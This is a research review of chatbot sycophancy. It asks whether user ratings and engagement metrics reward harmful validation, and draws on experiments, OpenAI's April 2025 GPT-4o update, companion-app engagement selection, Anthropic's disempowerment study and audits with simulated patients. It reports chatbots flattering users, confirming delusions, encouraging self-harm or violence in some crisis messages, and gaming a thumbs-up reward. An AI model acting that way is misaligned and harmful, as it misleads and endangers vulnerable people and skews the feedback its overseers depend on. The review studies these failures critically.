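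The ordinary chatbot moderated people's initial views, so that those who had leaned in opposite directions ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together than without a chat. With the more sycophantic chatbot, they ended up only 0.03 closer. The ordinary chatbot also made answers more accurate where a right answer existed. User feedback in this setting would have slightly favoured the chatbot that corrected people more.

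The tasks probably partly explain why these results differ from those of the studies on personal advice. Someone estimating a tax bill to earn a bonus wants the right number, and the answer has little bearing on their self-image. Conlon and Schwardmann expect stronger effects in matters closer to a person's identity. They also stress that their participants objected only to more sycophancy than an ordinary model shows.

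Together, the experiments suggest that approval rises steeply as an assistant moves from criticism to ordinary agreeableness, then levels off. If so, user feedback would discourage companies from releasing a more candid model, but would not keep rewarding them for adding more validation. The levelling off is less certain for personal advice, where only Hall and Hart tested for it. Cheng and colleagues also checked that their affirming version endorsed users' actions about as often as commercial models do, so approval may level off at a point where validation already makes people less willing to apologise.

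### Noticing flattery and minding it

User ratings would discourage empty agreement if people recognised it and resented it. People can recognise it when asked about it directly. In *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026), participants rated chatbots that researchers had made more or less sycophantic, and the two kinds differed by 2.32 standard deviations in perceived sycophancy, a very large effect. Participants noticed uncritical agreement most, and excitement much less.

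Without such a prompt, people often mistake agreement for fairness. Cheng and colleagues found that participants described the affirming version as "objective" or "fair" about as often as the disapproving one. PsyPost's *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are better than average* covers three experiments by Rathje and colleagues in which people discussed political issues such as gun control. Participants considered chatbots unbiased when they validated their views and biased when they questioned them. Users who sincerely rate a response as accurate can therefore still be rewarding validation.

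Rathje and colleagues also found that people's enjoyment came from validation, while a one-sided choice of facts made their attitudes more extreme. If the same is true of personal advice, an assistant could acknowledge a person's feelings, present the facts on both sides, and still keep most of its approval. Similarly, in Batista and Griffiths's number puzzle, the choice of examples caused the harm and praise didn't add to it.

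Some people do penalise flattery. It slightly reduced approval in Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment. They also cite a study by Sun and Wang on self-driving cars, in which agreement raised trust when it came without flattery. Bharadwaj and colleagues' raters were also lukewarm about obvious praise. Crude flattery seems to win less approval than simply accepting the user's account of events, which is harder to spot.

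Outside the laboratory, reactions to validation are divided. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) examined users' posts about ChatGPT's sycophancy. Some users had concluded that its feedback was worthless because it would back any position, and a few lost faith in their own work once they realised its praise meant little. Others were grateful for the validation, including one who had supported people with severe depression and described it as healing. The posts come only from people who chose to write about the chatbot, so they can't show how common either reaction is. They also don't show whether distressed people tend towards gratitude or distrust.

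### What would count as evidence about vulnerable users

To find out whether vulnerable people share the general preference, a researcher would need to test for an interaction, meaning a difference between groups in the effect of validation:

approval = b₀ + b₁V + b₂U + b₃(V × U)

V is 1 if the assistant validates and 0 if it is candid, and U is 1 if the user is vulnerable and 0 otherwise. Validation changes approval by b₁ for users who are not vulnerable and by b₁ + b₃ for those who are. The experiments above roughly estimate b₁, because few of their participants were likely to be in crisis.

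If b₁ is positive, as the studies of personal advice suggest, underweighting would require b₃ to be negative and larger in size than b₁, while active selection would require b₃ to be positive. If b₃ is near zero, differences in approval can't explain why vulnerable people fare worse. A second interaction test, with harm as the outcome instead of approval, would then be needed to find out whether the same reply hurts them more.

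None of these experiments tested whether psychosis, suicidal thoughts or another acute condition changes the preference for validation, though several tested whether ordinary traits do. A trial of companion chatbots did look at a vulnerable subgroup, but it belongs with the research on vulnerable people.

| Experiment | Traits tested | Effect of validation on | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues, all three | Demographics, personality, attitudes to AI, use of AI | Quality, trust and wish to return | No trait significantly changed the effect |
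| Ibrahim and colleagues, single conversation | How often people use AI; relationship to the person they would normally ask | Ratings of support | No significant difference |
| Ibrahim and colleagues, three-week trial | Strength of social network, agreeableness, earlier trust in AI advice | Preference for AI over friends and family for advice, and three other main outcomes | No significant difference |
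| Conlon and Schwardmann | Frequency and purpose of AI use, worries about sycophancy | Decisions after an ordinary chat, not approval | Frequent users moved further from their first leanings; no other clear difference |

The test of social networks is the most relevant here, because isolation can make a user vulnerable. People with weaker networks did not shift further towards the agreeing assistant than people with stronger ones. If the same were true of people in a crisis, b₃ would be near zero and active selection would lack one of its requirements. But having few friends is only a rough sign of isolation, and people who complete a dozen scheduled conversations for an online panel are probably coping fairly well.

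Some effects on judgment did depend on people's traits. In one of the imagined disputes, people with more positive attitudes to AI became surer they were in the right after an affirming reply. Cheng and colleagues conclude that almost anyone can be susceptible, which leaves open whether validation affects vulnerable people more.

An experiment of this size could hardly detect whether a rare group differs from other participants, even if it measured the right trait. In the live chats, the affirming version scored 0.46 points higher for quality, with a margin of error of about 0.2. If 2 per cent of the 800 participants had been vulnerable, about eight would have used each version, and the margin of error for their preference would have been about 1.4 points. If 10 per cent had been vulnerable, the margin would have been about 0.6, so an estimate of 0.46 for them would be compatible with no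 preference or with one twice as strong as everybody else's.

Researchers also deliberately avoided distressing conversations, which is a sensible protection but excludes those in which validation could do the most damage. Cheng and colleagues asked for relatively low-stakes conflicts, and more than half of the people they recruited for the live chats did not take part because they recalled no conflict close enough to the examples. Naveed and Fain restricted their discussions to topics they considered harmless.

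An informative experiment would measure vulnerability before the conversation, because the chat might change how people answer. It would recruit enough people with the condition in question to estimate their preference separately, and offer them a kind but candid reply as the alternative to validation. It would then record both their rating of the reply and how they were doing some weeks later. To avoid having participants confide in a sycophantic chatbot during a crisis, the experiment could ask them to compare two written replies to someone else's problem, as in the imagined disputes. Their choices would then be harder to interpret, as annotators' choices are, because the problem wouldn't be their own.

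## Ratings and release tests from deployed assistants

Companies hold much of the data such an experiment would need. Their users bring real problems to a chatbot, sometimes during a crisis, and then rate its replies or come back the next day. Little of this evidence is public. OpenAI has explained how an overly agreeable update passed its release tests, and journalists have reported how much return visits mattered in the decision to release it. Anthropic has compared users' ratings with what happened in their conversations.

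### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April 2025. The company wrote a week later that the new version flattered people and also validated their doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. By Sunday the company could see that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring an earlier version on Monday, which took about a day.

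The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial in separate tests, including fresher data, changes to memory and a new reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI trains its models on several rewards at once, and it believes the changes together weakened the primary reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI did not say what the primary reward measured.

Changes that are harmless separately can add up to a harmful result. Suppose the primary reward scores replies that endorse a bad plan 0.3 lower than replies that question it. Adding a thumbs reward that favours endorsement by 0.2 would leave endorsement 0.1 behind. A different change that reduced the primary reward's 0.3 gap by 0.15 would leave endorsement 0.15 behind. With both changes, endorsement would be 0.05 ahead and training would start to increase it, although testing either change alone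 would have shown no problem.

Before launch, the combined version also generally scored well on OpenAI's standard evaluations, and the small group of users who tried it in an A/B test liked it. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but none of the release tests measured sycophancy. OpenAI launched the update because users liked it, despite the testers' impressions, and later called this the wrong decision.

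OpenAI was more certain about some parts of this history than about others.

| Statement | How OpenAI presented it |
|---|---|
| The update added a reward based on thumbs ratings | Fact |
| Users in the A/B test liked the update, and this decided the launch | Fact |
| Some expert testers had doubts | Fact |
| No release test tracked sycophancy | Fact |
| The changes caused the sycophancy in combination | "Early assessment" |
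| The changes weakened the primary reward | Belief |
| Thumbs ratings amplified the shift | Likely |
| Memory makes sycophancy worse | Seen in some cases, with no evidence of a broad effect |

The account is therefore better evidence about release decisions than about training. It shows that users approved of a sycophantic version and that the company released it for that reason. OpenAI reported no comparison with a version trained without the thumbs reward, so it is unclear how much that reward contributed. The A/B test also used aggregate measures, so its results are consistent with both underweighting and active selection.

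Lambert (2025), writing from outside OpenAI in *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, inferred that the company had trained a reward model to predict thumbs ratings and that GPT-4o had over-optimised against it. He argues that when training combines several rewards, a model improves most on whichever is easiest to raise. Praising users could well be an easier way to earn a thumbs-up than giving them better answers. Han and colleagues' chatbot, which learned to earn hearts by saying goodbye, is a documented case of the same problem.

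GPT-4o may have learned from users' approval before OpenAI added the thumbs reward. *Sam Altman's Sprint to Correct OpenAI's Direction and Fend Off Google*, in The Wall Street Journal, cites people involved in the model's training who said it owed much of its popularity to training on users' choices between side-by-side responses. ChatGPT offered users these choices millions of times a day. Early versions trained heavily on them improved little on internal tests of science and reasoning. Users liked the model so much that engineers kept relying on the choices for later updates, although some staff had warned against overusing them. If this account is right, removing the thumbs reward would not have removed the influence of user approval from the model.

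### Return visits and the decision to release

Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees for the New York Times article *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*. They report that by April 2025 the team in charge of ChatGPT had come to treat the rate at which people returned daily or weekly as an important measure. Engineers had built many versions of the April update and kept the few that scored highest on intelligence and safety. In the A/B test, users preferred the replies of a version that employees called HH. Four employees said users were also more likely to return to it daily. The retention metric therefore counted in favour of HH, even though it was sycophantic.

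The newspaper's account differs from OpenAI's on what the testers noticed and what caused the shift. OpenAI wrote that its hands-on testing had not explicitly flagged sycophancy and that some testers were more concerned about tone and style. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found HH too eager to keep conversations going and to validate users in over-the-top language. Three employees said the team had set up a discussion channel about sycophancy before the launch. The newspaper also reports that OpenAI's teams found they had given too much weight to exchanges that users liked, whereas OpenAI wrote only that user feedback had probably amplified the shift.

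Users' approval in the test did not predict the public reaction. ChatGPT's most vocal users complained at once. One mocked the chatbot by asking about a café for soggy cereal, and it said the idea had potential. People who complain may differ from the average user in the A/B test, and flattery may also please people at first but irritate them after a few days. The correction came from people who noticed the flattery and objected in public, and someone who believed the chatbot's praise would have had no reason to complain.

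OpenAI described the restored version of GPT-4o as more balanced, but it was still sycophantic, though less so than the version it replaced. It dated from late March, and Sam Altman, the chief executive, had written that the "last couple of" updates were too sycophantic. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the company kept it because it did not want to lose the March update's gains in mathematics, science and coding. GPT-4o remained the default until August, when OpenAI replaced it with the less validating GPT-5.

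Lambert doubts that companies train chatbots to bring people back. Leading people who shape models' behaviour at several AI companies told him that they were not thinking about retention at all. They were more concerned with practical problems, such as which sensitive requests a model should refuse. This is compatible with the newspaper's reporting, because a product team can choose the version with the best return rate even if the researchers who trained it never looked at retention. Han and colleagues found that retention is difficult to predict from individual replies, which makes it a poor reward for training, but companies can still use it to choose between finished models.

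Return visits remained a target after the update. In October 2025 Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told employees that the safer version of the chatbot was not connecting with users. A memo linked to the announcement set a goal of 5 per cent more daily users by the end of the year. OpenAI's spokesperson told the newspaper that the company tracks whether people return because return visits show that ChatGPT is useful. The reporting does not establish that the goal led to more validation, and OpenAI had by then introduced tests for sycophancy. But the company attributed weak engagement to a safer model, and that kind of pressure could lead it to make ChatGPT more validating again.

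### Companion chatbots selected for engagement

Makers of companion chatbots had openly tried for years to get users to return. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, March 2023) describes how Chai, an app on which people talk to artificial friends, mentors and fictional characters, measured engagement. Annotators were expensive, so the team used users' behaviour instead. A reply counted as engaging if the user kept writing after it, but not if the user pressed the button for a different reply.

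The team trained small reward models to predict these reactions. The chatbot, a model with six billion parameters, stayed the same. It drafted four replies to each message, and the app sent the one with the highest score. This is the best-of-N method that Shapira and colleagues analysed, with N equal to 4. In the main test, separate groups of new users got the chatbot with one of three reward models, or with none, for 30 days. The table shows the changes relative to the group with no reward model.

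| What the reward model predicted | Conversation length | Users still active on day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| The user will keep writing | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user will not ask for a different reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

Choosing replies that kept people writing had the largest effect on conversation length but the smallest on whether users were still using the chatbot a month later. A company that switches from one behavioural measure to another may therefore end up with a chatbot that behaves differently. In other tests, conversation length increased by up to 70 per cent.

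Star ratings were less useful to Chai. Users gave 84 per cent of the replies they rated the top score of four stars, so a top score hardly distinguished good replies from ordinary ones. A reward model that predicted four-star ratings had no clear effect on conversation length, while one that predicted at least three stars increased it by about 10 per cent. Most of the information was in the low ratings. If the same is true of thumbs ratings, then when a harmed user does not give a thumbs down, the developer loses one of the few signals that could have protected her.

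Irvine and colleagues measured only engagement, not whether the selected replies were more validating or whether the people who stayed were better off. Many things can change engagement; delaying each reply by one second, for example, shortened conversations by 3 per cent. The study shows that a company can raise retention considerably by selecting replies, even with a weak model and no further training of the chatbot.

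Meta's character team later did something similar on a much larger scale. Nie and colleagues report that seven of the eight versions released after the public launch in July 2024 increased engagement in A/B tests, by up to 8.8 per cent for breadth and 19.4 per cent for depth. Over all 15 versions, the share of replies with a positive sentiment rose from about 45 to 60 per cent, and the share with a preachy tone fell from about 25 to under 18 per cent. Fewer lectures are probably an improvement for most users, but the preachy share may also fall when a chatbot stops raising objections that someone needs to hear. The team did not report a separate measure of sycophancy or of users' welfare.

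The one failure was version 12. On users' conversations, the team's reward model scored the new replies above the previous version's 70.7 per cent of the time, but on internal conversations it did so only 43.7 per cent of the time. The version also used far more emojis. In the A/B test, breadth hardly changed and depth fell by 2.9 per cent, which showed that the reward model had stopped tracking engagement. The team decided to treat any win rate above 65 per cent as a warning. A version that increased engagement by harming some users would have passed the same A/B test.

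Engagement signals can also differ in whether they favor longer conversations. Both versions that Han and colleagues trained to earn hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions as the version without that reward, whereas HH pushed too hard to keep people talking.

### How often conversations risk distorting a user's judgment

None of these release tests compared approval with the content of the conversations. *Who's in Charge?*, a January 2026 paper by Anthropic researchers and two outside colleagues, did. The researchers call a person situationally disempowered to the extent that her beliefs about reality are inaccurate, her value judgments are not authentically her own, or her actions conflict with her values. A transcript seldom shows what someone truly values, so they mostly measured disempowerment potential, the risk that a conversation leads to one of these outcomes.

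They rated three kinds of potential as none, mild, moderate or severe.

- **Reality distortion:** the chatbot may distort what the user believes about the world. The rating is moderate if it validates questionable beliefs and severe if it confirms delusions.
- **Value judgment distortion:** the user lets the chatbot decide what is right or wrong, or whether someone is a good person.
- **Action distortion:** the user hands over personal decisions or has the chatbot write messages that should express her own feelings.

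Of the three kinds, reality distortion is the closest to harmful validation. If the chatbot told the woman who wants to stop her tablets that she knows her body better than any doctor, the reply would probably count as moderate reality distortion, since validating even one questionable belief can reach that level when health is at stake. The other two kinds are broader and can include replies that validate nothing. For example, someone who asks a chatbot to write a break-up message may be handing over something important, but the chatbot has not necessarily affirmed anything by writing it.

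The researchers started with about 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. One Claude model screened out conversations with little relevance, such as purely technical work, which left about 110,000. A stronger Claude model then rated the remaining conversations. On a test set of 50 conversations, its ratings matched a human's exactly 74 per cent of the time and were within one level 96 per cent of the time. The rates below are therefore rough estimates.

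Severe potential for reality distortion, the most common kind, appeared in 0.076 per cent of conversations, or about one in 1,300. The other two kinds each appeared in more than one in 10,000. Severe vulnerability, which includes acute crises and immediate safety concerns, was more common, at about one conversation in 300. The researchers point out that small rates still matter at large scale. A service with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe reality distortion potential and 300,000 with a severely vulnerable user.

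About 8 per cent of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of some kind, compared with about 5 per cent on health and under 1 per cent on software. In conversations that might distort beliefs, the chatbot most often validated what the user already thought and seldom invented facts. In some of the most severe cases, it treated ordinary coincidences as proof that relatives or intelligence services were following the user, or accepted a user's claim to be a prophet. Users typically asked for confirmation, received it and built on it, so the risk grew as the conversation went on. This resembles the spiral that Chandra and colleagues simulated, although their simulated user was perfectly rational.

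More vulnerable users had more conversations with disempowerment potential. Active selection would produce this pattern, but so would other causes. People in distress talk more about relationships and health, and they may bring more doubtful beliefs for a chatbot to validate. The rating scheme also contributes because its instructions require the rating model to consider the stakes and the possible harm to the user, so the same reply can receive a more severe rating when the person is vulnerable.

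### Approval when users adopt false beliefs

The ratings came from a separate sample of 563,612 conversations from October 2024 to November 2025, because Anthropic keeps rated conversations for longer than ordinary ones. Users had given a thumbs-up in 79.8 per cent of the conversations in this sample. For each of the three kinds of disempowerment potential, conversations with a moderate or severe level received a thumbs-up more often than this average. The researchers found a consistent pattern across subject areas, so the difference is not merely due to people rating personal conversations more generously than coding sessions.

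This is direct evidence from the people who asked for help, which most audits of preference data lack. It suggests that users probably don't generally notice this kind of risk and give lower ratings because of it. It does not show that they would choose the risky reply over a candid one, because nobody rated an alternative. Each rating also covers an entire conversation, so a user who received a lot of useful help with a letter and one piece of false reassurance might press thumbs-up because of the letter.

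Timing may account for part of the difference. The share of thumbs-up ratings rose from about 73 per cent in December 2024 to about 84 per cent in the autumn of 2025, and conversations with disempowerment potential became more common over the same period. The researchers compared those conversations with the average for all months. If all of them had come from the last few months, timing alone would have put their thumbs-up share nearly four percentage points above that average. Comparing conversations within each month would remove this problem.

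The researchers also checked whether the risk had become real. In the December sample, they found that users had adopted a distorted belief in 0.048 per cent of conversations and had acted against their values in 0.018 per cent. These are probably underestimates, because the researchers could count an outcome only if the user revealed it in the same conversation.

In the rated sample, users gave these conversations a thumbs-up more often than average when they had adopted false beliefs, but much less often when they had acted against their values or accepted a moral judgment that was not their own.

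Approval rates differed with whether users had recognised the harm, not with whether they had acted on the chatbot's advice. Some people who adopted false beliefs acted on them by ending relationships or confronting supposed conspirators, but most people who adopted such beliefs still held them. The researchers took remarks such as "you've opened my eyes" as a sign of a new belief. Many people who had sent a message written by the chatbot regretted it at once and said that it did not sound like them.

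Some of this split comes from the definitions. The researchers often identified an action as distorted because the user had expressed regret, and someone who regrets following advice will probably rate the conversation poorly. That group leaves out people who acted against their values without noticing, or who noticed only after they had closed the chat. The result for moral judgments is the least certain, because the researchers could not find a confirmed example to check their classifier against.

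Even so, the high approval for false beliefs is a serious problem for any company that trains on ratings. It supports the earlier inference that feedback is least reliable when a chatbot has already persuaded the user. Users can only give a thumbs-down to harm they have recognised, and a user with a firm delusion might never recognise it.

The researchers also tested users' preferences by comparing how popular each subject area was in a given month with how many of its conversations had disempowerment potential. The two rose together in mental health and psychology (a correlation of 0.92) and moved in opposite directions in software development (−0.92). This is weak evidence that validation attracts people to personal subjects, because there were only about 14 months of data and any two quantities that both rise steadily will be strongly correlated. The researchers add that the same pattern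 could appear even if users disliked disempowerment in every subject.

### Selecting replies with a preference model

Companies do not have to train on raw ratings, so the researchers also tested a preference model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies. They first had Claude write 3,600 conversations that ended with an opportunity for disempowerment, such as a user asking the chatbot to confirm a suspicion or make a decision. They kept the 360 that most often drew a disempowering reply from a chatbot told to be as validating and decisive as possible.

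For each of these prompts, they generated 32 replies from Claude Sonnet 4.5, this time without those instructions. They then applied best-of-N, using the preference model to select a reply from increasingly large sets. For comparison, they used two imaginary preference models, one that always selected a disempowering reply when one was available and one that always avoided such replies.

The real preference model changed the rate of disempowering replies very little, even with stronger selection. In terms of Shapira and colleagues' theorem, its ranking of a reply had almost no overall relation to whether the reply was disempowering. This is better than the users' ratings would suggest, since a model that had only learned to predict thumbs-up ratings might have favoured such replies. But it also gives little protection. If Claude already validated a user in three replies out of ten, it would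 still do so in about three out of ten after selection by this model.

The average could also hide differences between kinds of prompt. The test mixed delusions and conspiracy theories with everyday requests for direction, and some replies that counted as disempowering were not obviously harmful. In one published example, a tired user who has not eaten by one o'clock asks the chatbot to decide what to do next. Two replies recommend eating before more work, but one simply tells the user to stop and eat, while the other hands the decision back. The preference model scored the first much higher, and a tired person might reasonably prefer it too.

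The grading was also noisy. The researchers found some pairs of replies that were classified differently for no apparent reason, and others that gave identical advice but in which only one reply added a phrase such as "you know best". The test is therefore better evidence about how directly a chatbot should advise people than about whether this preference model rewards validating dangerous beliefs. A version limited to prompts about paranoia, grandiosity and stopping treatment would be more informative.

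### Vulnerable people in the rated sample

Over the period, signs of vulnerability in the rated conversations increased more than any other risk factor the researchers tracked. By November 2025, about 4 per cent of the conversations showed moderate vulnerability, such as acute distress or a major disruption in the user's life. The rise in disempowerment potential was sharpest around June 2025, shortly after Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4. But it continued gradually over several months, so the researchers doubt that the new models explain all of it.

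Changes in topic explain only part of the increase, because the rates also rose within the riskiest subjects. The researchers consider it unlikely that people's lives became so much harder in a single year. Users may have become more willing to confide in Claude, and the mix of people who give ratings may also have shifted. As models make fewer basic mistakes, fewer people have a reason to complain about broken code, so personal conversations make up a larger share of the remaining feedback. The falling share of software conversations and the rising share of thumbs-up ratings both fit this explanation, though more flattering replies could also have raised approval.

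Whatever caused the change, it matters to a company that trains on ratings, because more of the training signal now comes from people in difficulty. By the end, they made up about 4 per cent of Anthropic's rated sample. In simulations by Williams and colleagues, models learned to target gameable users even when these were only 2 per cent of all users. But vulnerable users are not necessarily gameable, so the comparison matters only if many of them reward harmful validation.

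The main question the study leaves open is whether vulnerable users also gave higher approval to conversations with disempowerment potential. The researchers rated vulnerability and disempowerment potential in the same conversations and had a thumbs-up or thumbs-down for each conversation, but neither the main results nor the appendices give approval rates by vulnerability. The higher approval could therefore come entirely from people who were coping well, so the study cannot distinguish active selection from underweighting.

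The sample is probably large enough to measure vulnerable users' approval. If only 1 per cent of the rated conversations involved a vulnerable user, that would be about 5,600 conversations, enough to estimate the approval rate to within about one percentage point. If a tenth of those also had moderate or severe disempowerment potential, the margin of error for that smaller group would be a little over three points. The estimate would cover only people who chose to rate a conversation, but Anthropic could make it without exposing anyone to a sycophantic chatbot.

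## Chat logs, interviews and tests that concern vulnerable people

Anthropic's published results don't make clear whether vulnerable people receive more harmful validation than others, or whether they welcome it. Evidence on what they receive comes mostly from the chat logs of people who report harm and from tests with simulated patients. There is less evidence on whether they welcome it, and most of it is people's own accounts.

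### Logs from 19 people who reported harm

In *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) analysed the conversations of people who said that using a chatbot had harmed them psychologically. Participants shared their logs either through a survey between September 2025 and January 2026 or through the Human Line Project, a support group for such people. The researchers excluded unreadable files and logs that were not in English or showed no signs of delusion. This left 391,562 messages from the conversations of 19 people, with one person's conversations accounting for 31 per cent of the messages. Among messages with a known model, 81 per cent came from chats with GPT-4o.

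Nine of the 19 logs involved pseudoscientific theories, for example about travelling faster than light, and nine involved discussions of the chatbot's sentience. One participant died by suicide while messaging the chatbot.

The team, which included a psychiatrist, wrote 28 codes for things a message might do, such as praise the user, claim sentience or dismiss counterevidence. A language model then scored how well each code fitted each message, using the three previous messages as context. On 560 test items, it agreed with the majority of human raters 78 per cent of the time. Its errors were mostly false positives. In the half of the test that used random messages, it found the code in 49 of 280 cases, while the human majority found it in 25. The rates below are therefore more likely to be too high than too low.

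In 37.5 per cent of its messages, the chatbot described the user or the user's ideas as having grand significance, such as historic or cosmic importance. It compared one person, who believed they had invented faster-than-light travel, to Einstein. In 36.3 per cent of messages it summarised what the user had just said. Moore and colleagues count both as sycophancy, and give the total share of sycophantic messages as more than 70 per cent in one place and more than 80 per cent in another. Both totals are poor measures of harmful validation because they include summaries, and a good therapist also restates what a patient has said. The rate for grand significance is more informative, because telling someone that their unfounded theory will change history endorses it.

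The researchers also looked at how long conversations continued after each kind of message. After a message expressing romantic interest, from either the user or the chatbot, the rest of the conversation was on average more than twice as long as after other messages. Claims of sentience and of grand significance also preceded longer conversations. But a person who is deeply attached to a chatbot will probably both talk about love and keep writing. Selecting models for conversation length would favour these behaviours only if they caused people to keep talking, which the logs can't show.

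The chatbots responded inconsistently to people in crisis. Participants expressed thoughts of suicide or self-harm in 69 messages. The chatbots acknowledged their feelings in 66 per cent of these cases and discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help in 56 per cent, but encouraged or facilitated self-harm in 10 per cent. Participants expressed violent thoughts about others in 82 messages, and the chatbots encouraged these thoughts in about a third of cases.

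It is harder to tell whether these people welcomed the validation. Many wrote affectionately to the chatbot and kept returning to it. But one participant showed it articles and acquaintances' views that contradicted its claims to be sentient, and the chatbot explained them away. This person was willing to consider contrary evidence and might have rated a candid answer well. The participants' later reports of harm also don't show how much they approved of the chatbot's replies while they were still writing to it.

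When a ChatGPT user asks for a new version of a reply, the exported file keeps both versions. The researchers had to choose one path through each conversation, so their data exclude many replies that users may have rejected. Those replies could have provided further evidence of what users preferred.

The study shows that some vulnerable people received a great deal of harmful validation. Because every participant had reported harm and there was no comparison group of ordinary users, the study can't show whether they received more than other people did.

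### Simulated patients and healthy controls

Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues (2026) did include a comparison group in *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health*, but all their users were simulated. They combined five vulnerabilities (depression, psychosis, mania, obsessive–compulsive disorder and insecure attachment) with six things a user might want, such as confirmation of a belief or permission for a risky action like stopping medication, which the woman with the tablets plans to do. A language model played each of the 30 resulting users three times with each of nine chatbots, all released in 2025 or earlier. A second model scored each of the 810 conversations from 1 (no concerning behaviour) to 10 (clearly harmful).

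The chatbots showed significantly less concerning behaviour towards simulated healthy adults who wanted the same six things. Among the vulnerable users, those with psychosis or mania drew the most and those with obsessive–compulsive disorder the least. Scores also differed greatly between chatbots. Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 1.02, close to the lowest possible score, and GPT-5 had the next lowest average, 3.02. Newer models generally did better than older ones from the same company, except for xAI's Grok models.

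Concerning behaviour increased as conversations went on, much as false confidence did in Chandra and colleagues' simulated spiral. To test whether early replies affected later ones, the researchers replaced the first seriously concerning reply in a conversation with a safer one and let the conversation continue. The chatbot's later replies were less concerning than in an unchanged copy of the conversation, and the difference lasted for all five exchanges they followed.

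The simulated users had instructions to draw out a safety failure, and each conversation ended once the model playing the user classed the attempt as successful, so these scores do not estimate how often real users encounter this behaviour. The scoring is reasonably credible, because when 27 doctors rated a sample of exchanges, their ratings correlated with the automatic ones at 0.49 and with each other's at 0.41. None of the doctors who named a specialty was a psychiatrist, but a psychiatrist among the researchers rated a third of the conversations and agreed with the automatic scores more closely than the doctors did.

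The comparison with healthy users is harder to interpret. Calling a bold business idea exciting is mostly harmless when the user is healthy and rested, but it could do real damage to someone who has barely slept for a week and feels invincible. The conversations given to the scoring model included signs of the user's condition, so the same amount of agreement could have received different scores. Anthropic's ratings have the same weakness. The comparison is good evidence that ordinary supportiveness is riskier for vulnerable people, but weaker evidence that chatbots agree with them more than with healthy users.

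### Accepting the premise

*Lost in Delusion* (Aquilina, Nihalani and colleagues, 2026) makes a closer comparison by keeping the user's distress the same and changing only whether the user is deluded, for example about a spiritual mission or a sentient AI. The study simulated both versions of 30 invented people based on 40 published cases. Each conversation lasted 16 turns and moved from small talk to thoughts of self-harm, suicide or violence. The study tested four open models, which anyone can download, and two proprietary ones, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.5.

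The results include two measures that are easy to confuse. One is the share of all replies that at least partly confirmed a delusion. The other is the share of replies that confirmed a delusion or enabled harm, among those that validated the user's emotions.

| Measure | Chatbots | User distressed and deluded | User only distressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| All replies: confirmed a delusion | Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.5 | Under 5% | Under 6% |
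| All replies: confirmed a delusion | Llama-3.3-70B | 41% | Under 6% |
| All replies: confirmed a delusion | Three smaller open models | 53–61% | Under 6% |
| Emotionally validating replies: also unsafe | Four open models | 73–81% | 28–38% |

When the open models gave deluded users emotional support, they usually said something unsafe as well. The two proprietary models rarely confirmed delusions. Their rate was about the same as the open models' rate for users who had no delusions.

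Delusions also affected how often the chatbots suggested professional or social support. In the most dangerous phase, OLMo-3-7B did so at least once in 66 per cent of the conversations with distressed users, but in only 22 per cent when the user was also deluded. The proprietary models and Llama-3.3-70B suggested it more often to deluded users. The weaker models often failed to suggest support even though they detected the distress. When the researchers had chatbots assess it before replying, they rated it as moderate in at least 88 per cent of the late turns of delusional conversations, nearly as often as in the other conversations.

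Aquilina and colleagues distinguished validating a feeling from accepting a premise. Suppose the woman with the tablets believed that her psychiatrist had prescribed them to silence her. A chatbot could say that it must be frightening to feel unable to trust her doctor, which acknowledges her feeling without taking a position on her belief. Or it could ask how long the psychiatrist has been trying to silence her. Asking this involves no praise and little warmth, but it accepts her belief as true, and everything she says next will build on that belief.

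In delusional conversations, longer runs of replies that accepted the user's premise correlated with fewer suggestions of outside help (−0.44). When the user was only distressed, these runs correlated with slightly more suggestions (+0.26), probably because the premise was usually an ordinary account of a hard time. Runs of emotional validation correlated with fewer suggestions of help to about the same extent in both kinds of conversation, so validation does not explain why the chatbots did so much worse with deluded users.

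The researchers hypothesize that each premise a chatbot leaves unchallenged makes it harder for the chatbot to object later. But a poor model might both accept premises and fail to suggest help without one causing the other. The hypothesis fits the experiment in which one safer reply improved the replies that followed. A chatbot can also be safe without being cold. GPT-5.5 rarely confirmed users' delusions, and it dismissed their emotions less than Claude Haiku 4.5 did.

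The preference experiments suggested that people notice praise more readily than they notice that a chatbot has accepted their account of events. If that is also true of people with delusions, they would be least likely to mark a chatbot down in their ratings for accepting their account, which is the behaviour that did the most damage here.

### A companion chatbot trial with a vulnerable subgroup

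*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025) tested whether a chatbot affected real people's lives, which studies of simulated patients can't do. The researchers randomly assigned 183 adults to either chat with Replika, a popular companion app, or play word games for at least ten minutes a day for three weeks, and 155 completed the study. The two groups did not differ significantly in loneliness, social health or the effect they felt on their relationships.

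The trial also tested whether vulnerable people felt a greater effect. A clustering algorithm split the 78 chatbot users who finished into two groups, using their first-day answers on five indicators: number of current mental health conditions, loneliness, neuroticism, self-esteem and social health. One group, of 31 people, was worse off on all five than the other, of 47. This vulnerable group did not report a greater impact on their social lives (p = 0.40).

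The trial is a useful but weak check on the assumption that companion chatbots affect fragile people more. With groups of 31 and 47, it could reliably detect only differences of about two-thirds of a standard deviation or more. The harms that Ibrahim and colleagues found in their three-week trial were less than a third of that size. The "vulnerable" participants were those who were worse off than the others, which is a much milder condition than psychosis or suicidal crisis. The researchers also asked everyone not to tell Replika anything sensitive, so the conversations may have left out the subjects on which validation is most dangerous.

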